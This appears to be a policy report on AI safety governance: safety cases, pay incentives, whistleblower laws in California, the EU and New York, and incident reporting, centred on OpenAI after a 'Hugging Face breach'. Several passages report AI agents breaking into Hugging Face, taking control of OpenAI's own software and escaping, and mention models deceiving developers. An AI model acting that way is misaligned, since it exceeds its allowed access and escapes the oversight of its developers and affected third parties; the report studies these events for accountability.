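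Safety cases fail when people write them to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years. They left more than 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and they misjudged the one that probably caused the fire. Having this safety case was more dangerous than having none, because it led people to believe that someone had checked the hazards.

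OpenAI proposes to use safety cases earlier than most industries do. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues for requiring structured safety documents before certain kinds of advanced training runs continue. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", since nobody can yet argue about an AI model as rigorously as about an aircraft. The proposal is a sensible response to the Hugging Face breach, because the model mainly responsible was never meant for release, so a check just before release would not have stopped it.

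OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a system of gates in November. A model starts in research, is then used by staff, and may later be released to the public. Each move first requires a review of both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 explains that once staff use a model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. A bad model could therefore do damage months before customers see it.

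OpenAI has used at least one gate. Its *Path to Astra* reports that Astra was the first model the company judged able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules therefore required stronger safeguards before release, but the company was rewriting those rules at the time. Axios notes that most of the document dated from 2023, and its age is a good reason to update it. Still, revising a safety limit just as a product reaches it is awkward, and outsiders can judge the revision only if the company publishes each change with a reason. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification.

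OpenAI has also adopted part of what a good risk acceptance needs. It says that when it decides a model's remaining risks are acceptable, it records its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, which are close to reversal conditions. The commitment would be stronger if the record also had to name the person who accepted the risk.

### Pay

Managers' pay affects how willing they are to hear warnings. If a director's bonus depends on launching by June, a warning in May that delays the launch costs the director money. The simplest remedy is to stop tying the bonus to the launch date. Rewarding safety directly is harder, because companies usually reward what they can count and safety is hard to measure.

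Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. The company still told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, and paid its executives safety bonuses, because its formula relied on overall incident rates. After an outcry, the executives gave the safety part of their bonuses to the victims' families. A bonus for few incidents also encourages people not to report them. As Edmondson's study of nurses showed, the team with the fewest recorded errors may just be the one that reports the fewest.

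It is safer to reward managers for how they treat warnings, such as whether they answer on time and whether an outside reviewer finds the answers adequate. A company could also hold back part of a launch bonus for six months and cancel it if a fault appears that staff had already reported. Zohar's experiment gives this approach some support, although it used feedback rather than money. Supervisors improved when their managers could see how they ranked safety against speed.

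At AI companies, shares may matter more than bonuses. An engineer with $2 million in shares loses $40,000 if a delayed launch lowers the price by 2%, so a $10,000 reward for finding a serious fault would not cover the loss. Companies can't remove this incentive to avoid delays without changing how they pay everyone, but they can give the final decision on a launch to people who hold few shares or cannot sell them for years.

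### What the developers have adopted

Self-driving car developers have mostly borrowed their practices for investigating warnings from aviation. In aviation, a safety management system includes a policy that assigns responsibility, a method for assessing hazards, checks on whether safeguards work, and training. An industry consortium published guidance on adapting such systems to test fleets in 2021, three years after the crash in Tempe. Waymo's recall filings are unusually good evidence that the company uses such a system, because they give the dates on which its safety committees considered a problem and what they decided.

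Among AI developers, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 let staff anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to the executive in charge of it, and promised a separate route to the board for complaints about that executive. Anthropic also admitted that year that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, a small breach few outsiders would have discovered. xAI's 2025 framework mentions protection for employees who warn the government of imminent threats to the public. However, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reports that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published whistleblowing policies as of January 2026. They may have policies that only employees can read.

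The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports employees who raise concerns, called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company. It found that the new version wholly or partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The policy still lacked an appeal process, clear independence from executives, and regular reports on how the hotline performs. AIWI also credited OpenAI with setting deadlines for replies, but these appear only in the procedure for misconduct.

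Ratings like these can differ because they are based on different documents. OpenAI's 25% for speak-up culture was based only on its safety framework, although its separate policy on raising concerns already promised anonymity and protection from retaliation. Neither rating measures what happens to a report. AIWI warns employees that people who report internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That share could be this high because most people report internally first, even if doing so is no riskier than going outside the company.

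For OpenAI, which has published the most, it is possible to set its promises beside what is known about their use:

| Stated practice at OpenAI | Evidence of use |
|---|---|
| Anonymous hotline and review of safety concerns | No figures in the policy on reports or results |
| Disclosure of incidents within 6 or 12 business days | Six published together in September 2026, the oldest about 11 months old |
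| Halting a model within 35 seconds of a decision | On 20 September, stopping a job took 2.5 hours from the start of human review |
| Safety documents before training continues | Framework still in preparation in late September |
| Reviews before a model moves to wider use | Stronger safeguards for Astra; GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled |
| Pauses when safeguards prove inadequate | Two weeks of some training in August; the most capable models from 20 September to 1 October |

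The pauses are the most convincing entries because OpenAI lost time to them while competing with Anthropic. During the second pause, OpenAI looked for the cause of the escape and added blocks in two independent layers. Both pauses followed signs of danger that OpenAI's own staff or software had detected, though by then the Hugging Face breach had made such signs hard to ignore.

Evidence about the hotline is much weaker, and the dismissals of three safety researchers that autumn may have reduced its benefit. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals expose the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves. He leads AIWI, which had praised the policy nine months earlier. The reasons for the dismissals remain disputed, but what happened to their colleagues will probably influence employees deciding whether to use a hotline more than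 a 13-page policy document will.

Monitoring is the practice most likely to come under schedule pressure again. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If a training run would take ten weeks without monitoring and the company has no spare computers, that overhead adds two weeks. A manager whose run is already late could recover most of that time by turning the monitors off, usually without bad consequences.

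## Legal duties and outside channels

A manager who turns off safety monitoring to finish a training run on time, or launches a model with its evaluations half done, may not be breaking any law. An employee who reports this may have little legal protection, because most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts.

The United States has no single federal law protecting whistleblowers. Congress has protected private employees one industry at a time, often after a disaster. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) traces the protections in finance to the collapse of Enron and the 2008 crisis. Nuclear and airline workers also have their own protections, but AI workers do not, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill*. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower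 Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law covers every employee in the state, but only for reports of a suspected legal violation.

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco learns on a Friday that her company will launch a model on Monday, although a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon is only half finished. The results so far look fine. She objects, and her director decides to go ahead.

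### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. That January, the Institute knew of only OpenAI meeting both conditions, though more companies probably do now.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but does not otherwise require the developer to finish its evaluations. If the company's framework promises a full biological test before every launch, launching on Monday without it would be illegal, and any employee could report it. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it launches and may not make materially false statements about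 them, so it could not knowingly make a false claim on Monday that it had completed the test.

If the framework promises no such test and the company is open about what it skipped, the launch is probably lawful. The engineer then has to rely on a narrower protection for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who runs biological tests almost certainly qualifies, but a colleague who trains the model and notices that the test was skipped may not. The Institute thinks a court may have to decide whom the term covers.

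A covered employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". The text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A biological weapon could do that, but nobody has run the half of the test that might have given the engineer reasonable cause for concern.

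These rules give developers a reason to promise little. If a company commits to ten tests, skipping one can break the law, but a company with a vague framework may be able to skip all ten. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

A large developer must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting these dangers and violations of the act. It must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone a report accuses. These duties make it harder for managers to ignore a warning or keep it from the board, but they would not help before Monday. The first update might arrive four weeks after the launch, and the law does not require the company to delay the launch until it has investigated.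 The Institute adds that nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter.

If the company dismisses the engineer for a protected report, she can sue. Under the Labor Code section reproduced by FindLaw, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule could matter in a case like one at OpenAI, which dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

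A court can also grant temporary relief before it decides the case, and it must consider whether the company's conduct will deter other employees from speaking. But the fine for retaliation is only $10,000, while other violations of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million each.

The protection covers her reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. It doesn't explicitly cover telling a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR. Contractors have no explicit protection either, although AI developers often hire them to test models. Legislators took contractors out of the bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

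### The European Union

In the EU, an unfinished evaluation is more likely to be illegal in itself. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, regardless of what they have promised. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these companies and has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, have a model withdrawn, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues".

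The engineer could contact the office through an online tool. Anyone with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models can use it and answer follow-up questions anonymously, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the reporter within 14 whether it can handle the case, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It should then report what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

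Since the same date in August, the EU Whistleblower Directive has protected employees, contractors and suppliers who report breaches of the AI Act. An employer that harms someone who has made a report must prove that it had another reason. But the protection depends on having a contract under EU law, according to AIWI. The engineer in San Francisco can use the tool but probably isn't protected, while a colleague with an Irish contract who sends the same report probably is. The directive also protects some disclosures to the public, for example when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act in time. The signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter wanted something close to this from AI companies.

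### New York and Congress

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiations that weakened it, according to Fisher Phillips' *New Laws for New York Employers in the New Year*. Amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it closer to SB 53, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). From 1 January 2027, the act will require large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours.

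New York's general labour law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nothing illegal has happened. It also covers individual contractors, and the Institute notes that a risk of significant harm to one person can be enough. Before going to a public body, people must usually try to raise the problem with their employer, as the engineer has already done. She would need a reasonable belief that the danger exists, but would not have to show that it could injure more than 50 people.

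The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would apply a similar standard nationwide. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, then sue in federal court if the department did not act. Congress.wiki lists reinstatement and double back pay among the remedies. The bill would also stop companies from making employees waive these rights by contract, but it would not require a company to answer an engineer's warning.

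The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither version appears to have become law by early December. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January, someone will have to reintroduce it. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, writes that the original bill covers independent contractors, while Sayidali and colleagues write that it was the amendment that extended protection to them.

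| Law | Status in December 2026 | Does it protect contractors? | Is a lawful danger enough? | Deadline for answering the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | Only for covered employees, and only if the risk is catastrophic | Monthly updates from the company |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | In force | Yes, under EU-law contracts | Protection is for reports of breaches | Three months, or six in exceptional cases |
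| New York's general labour law | In force | Yes, if they are individuals | Yes | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Probably | Yes | None |

None of these laws would give the engineer an answer by Monday. They could still protect her job and expose a pattern of rushed launches, but someone inside the company would have to stop this one.

### Protection and rewards in the car industry

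Since 2012, federal law has protected employees of vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealers from retaliation for reporting a defect or a violation of safety rules to their employer or to NHTSA, the road-safety regulator. They have 180 days to file a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department. The law covers software engineers at carmakers. A company that sells only driving software probably counts as a parts supplier, because NHTSA treats software as vehicle equipment, but Congress did not write the law with such companies in mind. Test operators employed by a staffing contractor have a weaker claim to protection, because their employer may be neither a manufacturer nor a supplier.

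Vehicle law also has a gap in its protection for engineers who report unfinished tests. If a robotaxi engineer reports that nobody has finished testing how the cars handle cyclists at night, she may have to connect the missing test to a defect before the law protects her.

A 2015 law lets NHTSA pay company employees and contractors whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. They can receive 10% to 30% of what the agency collects. They must usually report the problem inside the company first if it has a channel that protects them from retaliation.

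Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, gave NHTSA evidence in 2016 that the company was not properly addressing an engine fault. Hyundai dismissed him that year and accused him of leaking trade secrets. In 2020 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to penalties that included $81 million in cash. In 2021 NHTSA made its first award under the 2015 law, giving Kim more than $24 million, the maximum 30% share of the cash.

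SB 53 offers no rewards. Even if California copied the vehicle scheme, a single violation would not qualify, because SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation and the scheme pays only when penalties exceed $1 million.

### Incidents that companies must report

Compulsory reporting puts the duty to disclose on the company, so a regulator can learn of a problem even if every employee is afraid to speak up. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes, but the agency extended the deadline to five days in 2025. Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty in 2024 because its reports omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The agency could punish the omission without proving that anyone at Cruise was to blame for the crash.

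Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI did not have to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Under the act, losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer can count only if the deception materially increases a catastrophic risk.

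In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend the act, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation. The proposal would cover conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Read literally, though, it would not cover agents taking control of OpenAI's own software, as they did a week earlier, because no third party was involved. Regulators would therefore still not learn of some of the most useful near misses. The act already covers unreleased models in one respect, since large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally.

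### Whether protection and rewards change behaviour

Little evidence exists yet on whether people use California's new protections. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly anonymized report on warnings from covered employees. A low number of warnings could mean either that there are few problems or that few employees qualify for the protections.

Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that a former engineer sued xAI in California in June 2026, claiming that the company had fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about its chatbot, Grok. No court has ruled on his claim.

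Most of the evidence on whistleblower rewards comes from fraud cases. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they can often claim a share of what the government recovers, and 14% elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

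In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee made a closer comparison between companies that a federal reward scheme newly exposed to whistleblowers and companies that state laws had already exposed. They estimated that the scheme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%. This is the best reason to think that rewards can help prevent harm as well as punish it.

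It is less clear that rewards would work for rushed AI tests. Fraud is illegal, often leaves a financial trail, and can lead to penalties large enough to pay for a reward, while a skipped evaluation may be lawful and may never cause visible harm.

Protecting employees from the financial harm of retaliation may encourage them to report problems even without a reward. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that employees complained more to the workplace safety regulator when their state raised unemployment benefits. Losing a job had become less costly, so people were more willing to risk it. Reporting a workplace hazard is closer to an AI engineer's situation than reporting accounting fraud is, though most of the workers affected earned far less than AI engineers do.

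### False reports, leaked secrets and cautious messages

Critics of stronger whistleblower laws worry that such laws attract false or trivial reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which runs a reward scheme for reports of financial fraud, received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and more than 14,000 came from two people. An agency can set such reports aside quickly once it recognises the sender. Honest but mistaken reports from employees take more time, because someone has to understand each one.

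Rewards do not seem to make weak claims much more common. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined lawsuits over fraud against the government. Where court rulings had increased whistleblowers' financial incentives, people filed more cases, and the government joined a larger share of them. That share should have fallen if money had mainly attracted weak claims.

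The danger of leaking secrets is more serious, since a report about a model's abilities could help a criminal or a competitor. The usual reply is that these laws direct people to officials, not the public. California exempts employees' reports under SB 53 from its public records law, but the Institute points out that the external channels are not required to keep a reporter's identity confidential. A 2016 federal law also protects people who reveal trade secrets to an official in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law may therefore be protected from dismissal in New York and still face a trade-secrets claim.

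The objection that is hardest to answer is that if regulators can demand internal messages, employees may stop recording their doubts, or copy a lawyer into every discussion in the hope of keeping it confidential. Engineers would then have less information when they most need it. Employees can lawfully avoid putting their doubts in writing, although destroying messages to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime.

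Lawmakers can reduce this problem by keeping reports meant for learning out of the evidence used to punish people. For instance, federal law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a weaker protection for military AI. A contractor that reported an incident in good faith would not face action over its contract "on the basis of that report alone". But the Defense Department could still act if it had another reason, so a cautious contractor might choose not to report.

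### What the 2026 inquiries can demand

The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents, written answers and testimony in its inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, and can ask a federal court to enforce those demands. It mainly polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so it has good reason to ask whether OpenAI's executives knew that monitoring was weak while the company described its safeguards to customers.

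State attorneys general have similar powers under their own laws. Nguyen and colleagues report that California's attorney general has served OpenAI with a subpoena, and that Montana and Florida also have inquiries. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can also sue a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. If investigators found that OpenAI had skipped a promised evaluation to meet a launch date, they could treat the omission as a violation without proving that it caused the breach.

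A Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican, is also investigating. Senate committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, and anyone who defies a subpoena can be prosecuted for contempt. The committees also claim the right to reject attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. This could matter if lawyers ran part of OpenAI's internal review.

A subpoena does not guarantee that the public will see the messages. The Federal Trade Commission must generally keep the documents it collects confidential unless it brings a case, and companies often settle before a trial. The Senate has more freedom to publish what it obtains. Republicans lose their majority there in January, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that incoming Democratic chairs have promised investigations of AI companies. They also report that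 Senator Ed Markey joked on election night about how many subpoenas his party would issue. The new chairs will have to decide whether to ask for the emails about monitoring and the approval to restart the tests on 7 July.
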